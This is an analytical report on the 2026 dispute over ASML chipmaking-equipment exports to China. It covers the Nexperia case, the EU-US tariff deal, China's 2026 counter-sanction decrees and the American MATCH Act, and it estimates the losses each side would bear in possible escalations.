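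In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia's management. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan, about €1 billion, according to Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026). It also asked the Chinese court to reverse the Dutch measures or give it Nexperia's main operating company for free. In November Nexperia claimed $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese units, accusing them of building a rival supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

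In mid-November the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from interfering with the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia. The officials plan to find out whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the company, which they deny. Wingtech has promised to appeal, but it may have less to recover as the two parts of the company become less dependent on each other.

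Nexperia's simple chips gave China faster leverage than scanners give the Dutch. A car factory without diodes stops within weeks, while a fab that cannot buy a new immersion scanner can keep using its old ones and loses output only as its expansion falls behind schedule. But blocking the chips also hurt China, because it pushed Nexperia's European side to build capacity elsewhere.

### The Turnberry deal

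The United States could put pressure on Europe through its tariffs. In July 2025 Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, agreed in Turnberry, Scotland, on a trade deal that set a US tariff of 15 per cent on most EU goods, half the rate the United States had threatened. EU exports to the United States reached a record €555 billion in 2025, according to Insider.gr's *Ο Επίτροπος Εμπορίου της ΕΕ συζήτησε με τις ΗΠΑ για κρίσιμα ορυκτά*.

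Chip equipment was one of the few products the EU-U.S. deal exempted from tariffs on both sides. Shilov, in *EU fab tool makers get reprieve in EU-U.S. tariffs deal*, estimated that a 15 per cent duty would have added about $13 million to the price of a DUV machine and up to $40 million to that of an EUV machine. American fabs would have paid much of this, because no American company makes scanners. The exemption therefore benefited both sides and is the deal's clearest sign of ASML's strength.

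European steel and aluminium producers did much worse. The 50 per cent American tariff on their products stayed in place, and EU steel exports to the United States fell by 30 per cent in the second half of 2025 from a year earlier. American officials told the EU to rethink its digital rules if it wanted lower duties, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU steel exports to US plummet 30 percent after Trump tariffs* (2026). The EU refused, but it had already accepted a one-sided tariff to prevent a higher one. In the joint statement of August 2025, it also said it planned to work with the United States on technology-security requirements in line with American ones. That sentence appears beside a promise to buy American AI chips, but American officials can also quote it when arguing about scanners.

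In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind the deal's 15 per cent rate. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that an official investigation finds unreasonable. On 25 November it proposed a rate of up to 15 per cent for the EU, or 20 per cent if it finds the EU's commitments unsatisfactory, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Companies can comment until 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January.

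The European Commission therefore has to argue about chip controls while the same American officials are deciding tariffs on EU goods. Raising those tariffs by five percentage points on €555 billion of exports to the United States would add almost €28 billion a year in duties, though the actual amount would be lower because some goods are exempt and trade would shrink. ASML expects about €9 billion of sales in China in 2026. Losing those sales might hurt the Netherlands more than the higher tariffs would, but the Commission negotiates for 27 countries, most of which sell no chip equipment.

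The Commission was cautious when EU trade ministers met in Brussels on 30 November, with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joining by video. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", and that he had serious concerns about the MATCH Act, the American bill that would tighten controls on allied equipment makers. The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales* also quotes the French trade minister, who promised a response if the bill hurt European companies. According to a Politico report carried by the Romanian news site Digi24, Šefčovič privately asked the ministers to handle the subject discreetly so as not to provoke Washington. A European diplomat told Politico of a worry that the dispute could endanger the benefits of the Turnberry deal. Politico's sources are unnamed, but their accounts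 fit the Commission's public position, which was to object to the bill without making threats.

### The Chinese decrees of 2026

China has meanwhile made it riskier for European companies to obey American law. In April 2026 its State Council, or cabinet, issued two decrees that took effect at once:

- Decree 834, on the security of supply chains, lets the authorities investigate foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones. They can then restrict a company's trade with China and its investment there.
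- Decree 835, on the extraterritorial use of foreign law, lets the justice ministry declare a foreign measure improper and order companies not to comply with it. Companies that disobey risk fines, frozen assets and a place on a "malicious entity list", according to Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026).

*Two Regulations, One Direction* (Mondaq, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, concludes that a company could face investigation under Decree 834 for ending a contract to comply with foreign sanctions. Decree 835 also lets Chinese companies sue those who enforce such foreign measures against them.

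Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain scanners in a Shanghai fab, a new American law requires it to stop, and the Chinese justice ministry orders it to ignore that law. If ASML keeps servicing the machines, it risks American penalties, including the loss of parts from its own San Diego site. If it stops, it risks a lawsuit in China, the seizure of assets there and perhaps limits on its purchases of Chinese materials. A Dutch refusal to license a shipment from Veldhoven would be harder to attack under Decree 835, because the Netherlands would be controlling exports from its own territory, but Decree 834 is broad enough to cover that case too.

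Neither decree defines its key terms, so officials have wide discretion. Their first steps concerned other industries. On 2 May the commerce ministry used an older set of rules to order companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026). Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security* (2026) reports that China had applied the new rules to a European Commission investigation into subsidies. In June the ministry published 22 articles on how it will conduct supply-chain investigations. On 30 November American agencies warned companies that Chinese authorities could punish them for following American export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks* (2026).

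China has not withheld anything from ASML under the decrees, so for the company they remain only a threat. They may already influence decisions, because a company that expects trouble in both countries has a strong reason to lobby against new American rules. In April, China's commerce ministry also warned that it would take "necessary measures" if the American bill became law.

### The Dutch foreign minister in Beijing

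Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, travelled to China on 23 November 2026, his first visit since his government took office in February. Earlier talks had partly prepared for the visit. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had been in Beijing in July, when both governments agreed to encourage Nexperia and Wingtech to settle their dispute through consultation. On 5 November, officials from both countries held the ninth meeting of their regular dialogue on export controls.

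On 25 November Berendsen met Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and the foreign minister, Wang Yi. According to Nieuws.nl's *Berendsen bespreekt mogelijke nieuwe VS-restricties ASML in China*, Berendsen told reporters afterwards that the most important thing was for Congress not to pass the American bill. He said he had stressed that the Netherlands decides on its own export controls. The Nexperia case was still open, and Wang asked for a fair environment for Chinese companies.

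In a joint declaration, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers recognised the importance of close contact on semiconductors and reaffirmed the export-control dialogue. The Netherlands also restated its one-China policy, and both sides saw a need for international cooperation on AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作*, a Taiwanese news report.

Neither side announced a concession. The Dutch did not relax a licence requirement, and China did not lift the April rare-earth controls or drop its demands over Nexperia. Chinese state media nevertheless presented the visit as an adjustment of Dutch policy. Global Times' *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (2026) quoted a Beijing professor who said the Netherlands now gave priority to economic cooperation. The Dutch statements support a narrower reading, that both governments opposed the same American bill,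 China because it wants to keep receiving the machines and their servicing, and the Netherlands because it wants to make its own decisions on export controls.

That overlap is awkward for the Dutch because supporters of the bill in Washington can cite the declaration as evidence that the Netherlands is too close to China. The day after the meeting, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the American bill (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also noted that the United States still allowed some advanced AI chips to go to China while asking its allies for tighter controls.

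## The MATCH Act, 2026

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is the American bill that Sjoerdsma objected to. It would write controls on chipmaking equipment into law and set a date by which allied countries must match them. Until now the Commerce Department has made these rules and could change them at any time. It has not updated them substantively since December 2024, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* The bill's sponsors want to take much of the decision away from the department.

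On 5 December 2026 the MATCH Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators had not yet published the final wording. The Senate and House versions differed on points that matter a great deal to ASML.

### Machines and factories

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gives the Commerce and State Departments 60 days to draw up a list of equipment and a list of factories.

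A machine or component goes on the equipment list if no "country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) makes an equivalent in sufficient volume and of comparable quality. Sufficient volume means enough to meet 75 per cent of those countries' current demand. To judge quality, officials must ask whether makers of advanced chips in other countries would be at least as willing to use the Chinese tool in mass production as the market leader's. Aishengna has delivered five immersion scanners, which would fail both tests. Officials judge this as of the day the bill becomes law, so later Chinese progress might not take a machine off the list.

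Whatever the officials conclude, the list must include every immersion DUV machine, with no overlay limit, and everything that already needs an American licence for any destination in China. It must also include cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, and tools for making the vertical connections in stacks of memory chips.

The bill requires "countrywide controls" on this equipment, defined as a licence requirement with a policy of refusal. The Dutch government already requires a licence for the immersion models that ASML sells to China, so the main change for ASML would be how applications are decided. Dutch officials can now approve an NXT:1980i for a Chinese maker of 28 nm chips, but under the Senate text ASML could not expect to get such a licence.

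The factory list covers any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced-node chips. It also covers Chinese makers of chip equipment and every plant of SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, whatever those plants make. Nearly all foreign supplies to these sites would stop, including dry scanners and spare parts.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the MATCH Act names companies because its sponsors fear that a company will buy a machine for an old plant and later move it to an advanced one.

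The Senate text extends this treatment to any firm that has a joint venture, a research agreement or a "similar type of arrangement" with a listed company. Read literally, that could include an ordinary 28 nm fab that tests a new tool with a Chinese toolmaker. New Chinese fabs have to buy half their equipment domestically, so many may have such agreements.

Countrywide controls would not apply to a fab that already exists in China on the day the bill becomes law, as long as a company based outside the countries of concern owns and operates it. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an and TSMC's plant in Nanjing are examples. A plant would lose the exemption if a Chinese company bought it, and a foreign-owned fab built later would not qualify.

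### The deadline for allies

Suppose the President signed the Senate text on 20 December 2026. The main steps would then be:

1. From that day, the Commerce and State Departments must press each supplier country to adopt countrywide controls on the listed equipment, and to refuse licences for supplying or servicing the listed factories.
2. By 18 February 2027 (60 days), they send both lists to Congress.
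3. By 20 March (90 days), they brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might persuade the allies.
4. By 19 May (150 days), Commerce issues the controls on American-made equipment, and the two departments certify whether each ally has matched them.
5. If the departments use the bill's only waiver, they can postpone the certification to 17 August (240 days).

The waiver can be granted only once, and the Defense and Energy Departments must agree to it. Officials must certify that the ally is taking concrete, verifiable steps towards equivalent controls, and tell Congress what they have done to prevent China from stockpiling in the meantime. The last condition reflects the buying surge before the Dutch controls of 2023.

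If an ally has not matched the controls, the departments certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine American national security. Commerce must then apply American rules to that country's equipment.

Under this procedure, the rules follow only if officials certify that talks have failed, so an administration that wanted more time could keep negotiating and miss the deadline. That would break the law, but the bill contains no penalty and no automatic consequence.

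### How American law would reach a Dutch machine

The bill's controls cover any item that is, or can be made, subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Under the Senate text, a foreign product qualifies if it has any American content, if its maker used American technology or a plant equipped with it, or if it contains a chip presumably produced with American tools.

An ASML scanner meets all of these tests, and replacing every American part would not help ASML as long as the machine contained chips. The zero threshold matters more for products that contain no chips, such as photoresist.

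Commerce could apply the rules to the finished machine or to its American parts. It could, for example, allow Cymer to ship lasers from San Diego to Veldhoven only if ASML did not install them in scanners for China. ASML could buy lasers from Gigaphoton in Japan instead, but Japan would be under the same pressure. The simplest method, which BIS could use today without the bill, would be to take the Netherlands off the list of 33 countries that BIS exempted in December 2024.

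If an ally introduces its own controls, Commerce may lift the American ones for that country's exports. If the departments find that the ally has since weakened its rules, they must restore the American controls within 60 days. The 2024 arrangement for the older immersion machines worked similarly, but the MATCH Act would cover much more equipment and also prescribe how the ally answers applications.

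### The House version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from a rewritten text, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gives allies more time and has milder rules on servicing, but it leaves American officials less room to delay.

| | Senate text | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of equipment and factories | After 60 days | After 90 days |
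| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| When American rules follow | After officials certify that diplomacy has failed | Unless officials certify that all allies have matched |
| Chip companies covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| New equipment | Policy of refusal | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Policy of refusal | Licence required |
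| American content that counts | Any | Only controlled content |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The difference in what triggers the American rules may matter more than the number of days. Under the House text, Commerce must impose controls unless it can certify that every supplier country has complied. The text also forbids officials to use the waiver in ways that let allies keep weaker rules or that harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

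Under the Senate text, ASML could not sell Hua Hong even a dry scanner for a plant making simple chips. Because the House text lists fewer companies, it would allow such sales to Hua Hong for plants that do not make advanced chips.

The two versions have much the same effect on immersion machines. The House text refers to an American control-list entry for scanners and removes one of its parameters, evidently the overlay limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the committee also dropped the original House bill's ban on cryogenic etching tools, leaving immersion lithography as the only kind of machine the countrywide ban singled out.

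The House text would leave an allied government less freedom after it complied than the Senate text would. The House text would require American officials to reimpose controls if an ally weakened its own through "licensing administration policies or practices", so the Dutch could not keep a strict law and then approve many applications. It also applies an existing exemption from the ordinary rules on public consultation and court review, so ASML would have little chance of challenging the controls in an American court.

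The House text requires a licence for servicing but does not state that officials should normally refuse one. A reporting clause makes this less clear by requiring officials to review service applications "under the same standard". That phrase could refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding clause, or it could mean only that America and its allies must use the same standard.

The final bill apparently follows the milder reading. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Bloomberg) reports that negotiators softened the servicing provisions, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission but would not face an outright ban. The deadline is less clear. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives allies eight months, as in the House text, while *Mỹ thúc đẩy dự luật kiểm soát xuất khẩu chip*, from the Vietnamese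 broadcaster VOV, reports 150 days in the latest draft.

### What a servicing ban would do

Both versions define servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, testing, software updates, training, process adjustments and the sharing of good maintenance practice, whether an engineer does the work on site or remotely. This closes the gap in the Dutch rules, which control special parts, software and technology but not an engineer's labour.

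Much of this work is preventive. Engineers replace worn parts before they fail, check the lens and the sensors, clean the system that holds the water under the lens, and recalibrate the moving tables so that each layer is printed in the right place. They also help a fab adjust the scanner to a new process.

Estimates of how long scanners would last without ASML differ widely, partly because "last" can mean different things. Some parts wear out on a fairly predictable schedule. The laser in an immersion scanner fires about 6,000 times a second, and its discharge chamber lasts for some tens of billions of pulses. A laser that fires 40 per cent of the time produces about 76 billion pulses a year, so a busy scanner may need a new chamber every year or sooner. A fab with spare chambers can continue until they run out.

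The machine would probably lose accuracy before it stopped working. A scanner that has drifted by 2 nm can still print many layers of a 28 nm chip, but it may be useless for multiple patterning at 7 nm. A ban would therefore hurt advanced production first, as the sponsors want, and ordinary chips later, unless fabs moved their best-maintained machines to the advanced lines.

The nearest precedent is evidence against claims that scanners would stop within weeks. Since October 2022 Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have needed a licence to service their tools in advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC has since moved to a newer process and made plans to increase its output several times over, so its fabs evidently found other ways to keep enough of their etching and inspection tools working. Losing service may affect scanners more, because they are harder to maintain than etching tools and only ASML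 knows the whole machine.

Chinese engineers would try to take over maintenance of the installed scanners. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times, expects that the work would probably go to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and collect their data. That would give China's most promising scanner maker the experience it lacks.

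Chinese fabs already fit some ASML machines with reverse-engineered and grey-market parts. They could also strip one immersion scanner in three for parts and still have about 230, far more than China uses for AI chips. Parts that wear out in every machine, such as laser chambers, would remain scarce, and nobody in China can yet make a replacement lens of Zeiss's quality.

A ban would probably raise costs and lower yields at advanced fabs within a year or two, but it would also help China build expertise in maintaining scanners faster. Under a licence requirement, American officials could refuse applications for SMIC's advanced lines and approve those for a maker of car chips, which would leave fewer fabs with a reason to turn to Aishengna. But the result would depend on who was in office, and one of the bill's purposes was to remove that dependence.

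### What ASML could lose

A servicing ban is usually estimated to cost ASML $1 billion to $1.5 billion in revenue. The estimate appears in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary by the Dutch technology site IO+ of a report in Het Financieele Dagblad. ASML's accounts support that order of magnitude. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) puts China's share of ASML's total sales in 2025 at 29.1 per cent, which comes to about €9.5 billion. Machines made up about €8.1 billion of that, leaving €1.4 billion, or $1.7 billion, for servicing and upgrades. The usual estimate would be 2 to 3 per cent of ASML's expected sales for 2026.

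New machines are worth much more. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in total sales to China is at risk. This is an upper limit, because ASML could probably still sell dry scanners to ordinary fabs outside the named companies, and could supply existing foreign-owned plants.

The investment bank JPMorgan estimates that the new controls could cut ASML's expected revenue for 2028 by 10 per cent, VOV reports. That is half of China's present share of sales, so the bank probably assumes that some Chinese business would continue, that ASML would sell some of the machines elsewhere, or that China's share would have fallen anyway. Ten per cent of the sales forecast for 2026 would be about €4.5 billion. According to the report, the controls are also expected to affect Zeiss and Trumpf.

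ASML's full order book would soften the loss of machine sales, and customers have already expressed interest in orders for 2029 and 2030. Those orders would not make up for lost servicing, because machines have to be serviced where they are installed.

The act would also hurt chip buyers. The Hindustan Times argues that China could not expand its production of 28 nm chips without new immersion machines, so supply would tighten for carmakers and electronics companies around the world. Older memory chips would become scarcer too, while the industry is counting on new Chinese factories to bring down prices.

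### The case for the bill and the case against

The sponsors argue that China gets around American controls through allied companies. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, calls this the "allied gap". The sponsors' main example is the difference between American and allied rules on servicing. They also see immersion scanners as the best source of leverage, because China depends on foreign ones.

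Supporters of the MATCH Act cite a finding by the House Select Committee on the CCP that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $9.5 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned companies in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. These figures show that the controls did not stop the purchases. They are weaker evidence that allied controls are looser than American ones, because they include sales by American companies, which were also legal.

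John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of that committee, also told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. The Dutch government made almost the same point in 2020, when it listed technological leadership among the aims of its export policy.

Opponents in Europe object first to the bill's reach beyond US territory. VOV reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen, does not want one state's decisions to take effect outside its own borders. Like the 2024 rule, the bill leaves the Dutch a choice, but only between refusing sales that they now consider harmless and having Washington refuse them.

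ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the record of earlier controls gives his argument some support outside lithography.

On 16 October the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and the equipment makers' association SEMI asked Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments. They warned that technical definitions written into law go out of date, and that rigid restrictions would damage cooperation with allies. Their members include companies that the bill is supposed to protect. Applied Materials earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, and the bill would tighten controls on American equipment as well.

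One conservative objection to the bill is that it would limit the President's freedom to bargain. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter essay by Amuse on X, gives a hypothetical example in which the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, offers to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese plants and to share intelligence about their users. In return, he wants to keep licensing sales to some older factories case by case. A president might reasonably prefer this to a wider ban that takes much longer to work, but under the bill he could accept it only if it had the same practical effect as the American controls.

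Supporters answer that a fixed deadline strengthens the President because the Dutch would know he has to act. The essay argues in response that the deadline makes one threat more credible but every other offer less useful.

Supporters and opponents of the MATCH Act can both cite the Dutch adoption of the American overlay limit in 2024. The Dutch adopted it after the United States issued a firm rule with a clear way out, much like the one in the bill, but the Commerce Department wrote that rule without any order from Congress. An administration willing to use its powers would not need the act. The sponsors' strongest argument for it is that this administration has not used those powers for two years.

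### From April to December

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington State Republican, introduced the U.S. House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April 2026 with five other Republicans and five Democrats. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, led the Senate version, joined by Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Later in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the House bill by 36 votes to 8.

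In June, reports spread that American officials feared an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied that one had, and a Dutch member of parliament questioned Sjoerdsma about it. Nothing made public since shows that a complete machine is there. The Shenzhen prototype contains parts from older ASML machines, which might explain some of the suspicion. The allegation was useful to critics of Dutch export controls, but the bill would add little to the restrictions on EUV machines, because Dutch controls already cover them.

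The sponsors' best route was the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. In June Baumgartner offered the text as an amendment to the House version (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). In mid-July the Senate's managers prepared to include it in their version, along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

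The defence bill then met opposition over the war with Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July and that the House passed its own on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The delay gave the Europeans time, but they used little of it. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, drawing on Politico, reports that European governments and the Commission spent months hoping that President Trump's pragmatic attitude to chip exports would stop the bill. An industry representative told Politico that they had reacted late.

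The Dutch took their objections to both Congress and the administration. They urged the EU to use every channel and urged European companies to lobby lawmakers directly. A senior European official said that when Brussels complained, the White House replied that the bill came from Congress and that the administration had not wanted it. The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. Politico asked Ricketts whether he would accept changes to protect European industry, and he said no.

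In November, political opinion in Washington turned further against the MATCH Act's opponents. On the 12th the chairmen of three House committees called for the defence bill to include the act. The same month a scandal at Nvidia led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign for 11 days, and members of both parties accused the company of doing too little to keep its chips out of China. Nvidia had helped to strip another chip bill from the defence package the year before, with White House support, but was now in a poor position to do the same. The Democrats had also just won control of the next Congress, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* describes Republicans openly breaking with Trump over China.

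On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes this as his first signal of support. His committee is responsible for export controls, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The people who described the talks to Eastland said the bills had changed little.

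### Where the bill stands

On the day Scott gave his approval, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a vote on a package that would combine the defence bill with an extension of government funding, which runs out on 11 December. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*, reported that Thune wanted the text released over the weekend of 5 and 6 December so that voting could begin the following week. As of 5 December negotiators had not released it, so reports of changes to the MATCH Act rely on unnamed sources.

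Several obstacles remain. Some Democratic senators want the package to cut off money for the war with Iran. In the summer the House tied its defence bill to the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that the Senate has not passed. Trump said he would sign nothing else until that bill reached him. He may also resist the chip measures, although he has not said so.

Jetten plans to raise the MATCH Act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Congress keeps to its schedule, it will have voted by then, and Jetten could only ask Trump either not to sign the bill or to enforce it gently. The Dutch trade minister has said his government would ask the administration not to enforce it. If the package fails, Mint expects stricter chip controls to be high on the new Congress's agenda.

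## How much bargaining power the Netherlands and the EU have

When Jetten meets Trump in Miami, he will represent the country that licenses exports of the world's only EUV machines. But his government has spent most of 2026 asking Washington for restraint and has made no specific threat. Whether it could do more depends on who can legally block those exports and on what each side would lose in a conflict.

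### Hubs and the power to close them

In *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman describe how states use economic networks to coerce one another. Payments, data and many goods pass through a few hubs because companies found that arrangement cheapest. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman call either use of a hub weaponized interdependence.

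To have this power, a state needs both a hub on its territory and laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owners. Domestic opposition may still stop it from using those laws and agencies. If several states share control of the hub, they may have to act together.

One of their cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. It is based near Brussels, and by 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In November 2018 SWIFT cut off a number of Iranian banks under American pressure, although the EU opposed the American sanctions. Its location in Belgium mattered less than American power over the banks that use it.

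ASML is not quite a hub in this sense, because a fab that cannot buy a new scanner can keep using the ones it has, whereas a bank cut off from SWIFT loses the ability to send payments that same day. ASML's position is closer to an older kind of power that Farrell and Newman distinguish from network power, which a supplier country has over buyers with no substitute. The American position fits their theory better, because almost every foreign chip machine contains American technology or chips made with it, and the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) lets American officials restrict exports of the machines on that basis.

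The Dutch government partly meets the condition of jurisdiction. It can stop a scanner from leaving Veldhoven, but the United States can stop the light source that an EUV scanner needs from leaving San Diego. Either government can therefore block an EUV machine, and building one requires the cooperation of both.

Dutch legal powers are narrower than American ones. EU law allows national controls only on grounds of public security or human rights, so refusing Intel a scanner to win a trade concession would be hard to defend. EUV machines are on the EU's common control list but normally go to the United States under a general EU licence for close partners, so officials have no individual application to refuse. The Netherlands also has no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to control a machine after it has left the country.

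The panopticon effect may be more useful to the Dutch. In mid-2026, ASML denied that an EUV machine had reached China and said it could account for every installed machine through remote telemetry (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). ASML's engineers also work inside Chinese fabs. American officials want to know what those fabs make, and the Dutch could offer to share what ASML learns there without withholding anything from an ally. But the information belongs to ASML, whose Chinese customers would object to sharing it.

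### What officials remember of the earlier talks

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, a preview of a research paper by Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about the talks of 2022 to 2024. Dylan asked why Washington had not applied the FDPR to ASML from the start. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Most cited the Biden administration's commitment to its allies, some worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, and one called the rule a "pistol on the table".

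The Dutch did get a narrower limit from the talks than the Americans wanted, and ASML kept shipping its newest immersion machines to China until the end of 2023. Dylan argues that this delay was not a sign of leverage, because the governments had agreed on the timetable in advance. But the Dutch may have bargained for that timetable. The interviews are also limited evidence, since there were few of them and former officials may prefer to remember that they were not afraid.

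Dutch influence seems to have come mainly from American goodwill. That would explain why that influence has shrunk under a US administration that puts tariffs on its allies, even though demand for ASML's machines is higher than ever.

Dylan sets three conditions for a middle-sized country to have real leverage over a larger power. The country must control something the larger power cannot easily replace, lose less than the larger power if supplies stop, and be able to survive escalation, including in other fields such as finance or defence. The Netherlands clearly meets the first condition, but checking the other two requires some arithmetic.

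### What each side would lose

The figures below use ASML's lost sales as a crude estimate of the Dutch loss. Lost sales are not the same as lost profits, and German suppliers would bear part of the loss. The figures assume that ASML's 2026 sales are €44.5 billion, the midpoint of its forecast, and that one euro is worth $1.185.

**The Netherlands matches the American rules.** IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports an estimate by ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15 per cent and operating income by 16–17 per cent. That would mean a loss of €6.2–6.7 billion a year. Servicing in China brings in far less than that, so the estimate probably includes lost machine sales. Operating income would fall by a larger percentage than revenue, which implies that Chinese business is more profitable than average.

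China would lose about 90 immersion machines a year and easy access to servicing, but this would hurt it later than it would hurt ASML. IO+ expects yields to fall after 12 to 18 months without maintenance, and reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. The United States would lose little at first, though it would pay more for ordinary chips.

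**If the Netherlands refuses, Washington could block only sales to China.** It could apply the FDPR to machines bound for China, or release American parts only for machines going elsewhere. ASML would lose the same €6.5 billion. The Dutch government would lose its say over licences, but it could tell Beijing that the decision was American. Dylan thinks the zero threshold of 2023 gave the Dutch this kind of cover. ASML would still face the Chinese decrees against companies that obey foreign sanctions.

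If the Netherlands refused and Washington stopped all American-made parts, ASML could not finish an EUV machine, because the light source comes from San Diego. The 65 standard machines it can build this year, at $180 million each, are worth $11.7 billion (€9.9 billion). The stoppage would also hold up High-NA machines, and immersion machines until ASML had approved other lasers. But Intel, Micron, Samsung's Texas plant and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, would get no EUV machines either. China cannot buy them anyway, so it would gain ground on everyone else. A long stoppage is therefore hard to believe. A stoppage of a few weeks is easier to imagine, because it would delay deliveries without cancelling them.

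If Europe withheld machines or servicing from American fabs, ASML could lose about $510 million a month in sales. The United States accounted for roughly 16 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, or €5.2 billion for the year. There is no good public estimate of the American loss, but one planned plant gives an idea of the scale. The first phase of a chip factory in Grimes County, Texas, will cost more than $16.8 billion, according to the newsletter Amuse on X. If the plant were complete except for its scanners, and its owner wrote off the cost evenly over five years, each idle month would waste $280 million. Two such plants would cost the United States $560 million a month, more than ASML would lose in American sales.

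A ban on servicing would be faster but less reliable, because ASML has staff, workshops and spare parts in the United States, where Dutch law does not apply. American fabs would eventually run short of parts such as collector mirrors, but only the German company Zeiss makes these, so the German government would have to take part in the ban.

| | Loss to ASML | Loss to the United States | Loss to China |
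|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch match US rules | About €6.5 billion a year, before resale | Small, through dearer ordinary chips | About 90 immersion machines a year, easy servicing |
| Dutch refuse, US blocks sales to China | The same | Much the same, plus Dutch ill will | The same |
| Dutch refuse, US stops all parts | At least €9.9 billion a year | EUV machines for its own fabs and for TSMC | Some immersion machines |
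| Europe withholds from US fabs | €5.2 billion a year | Perhaps $280 million a month for each idle plant | None |

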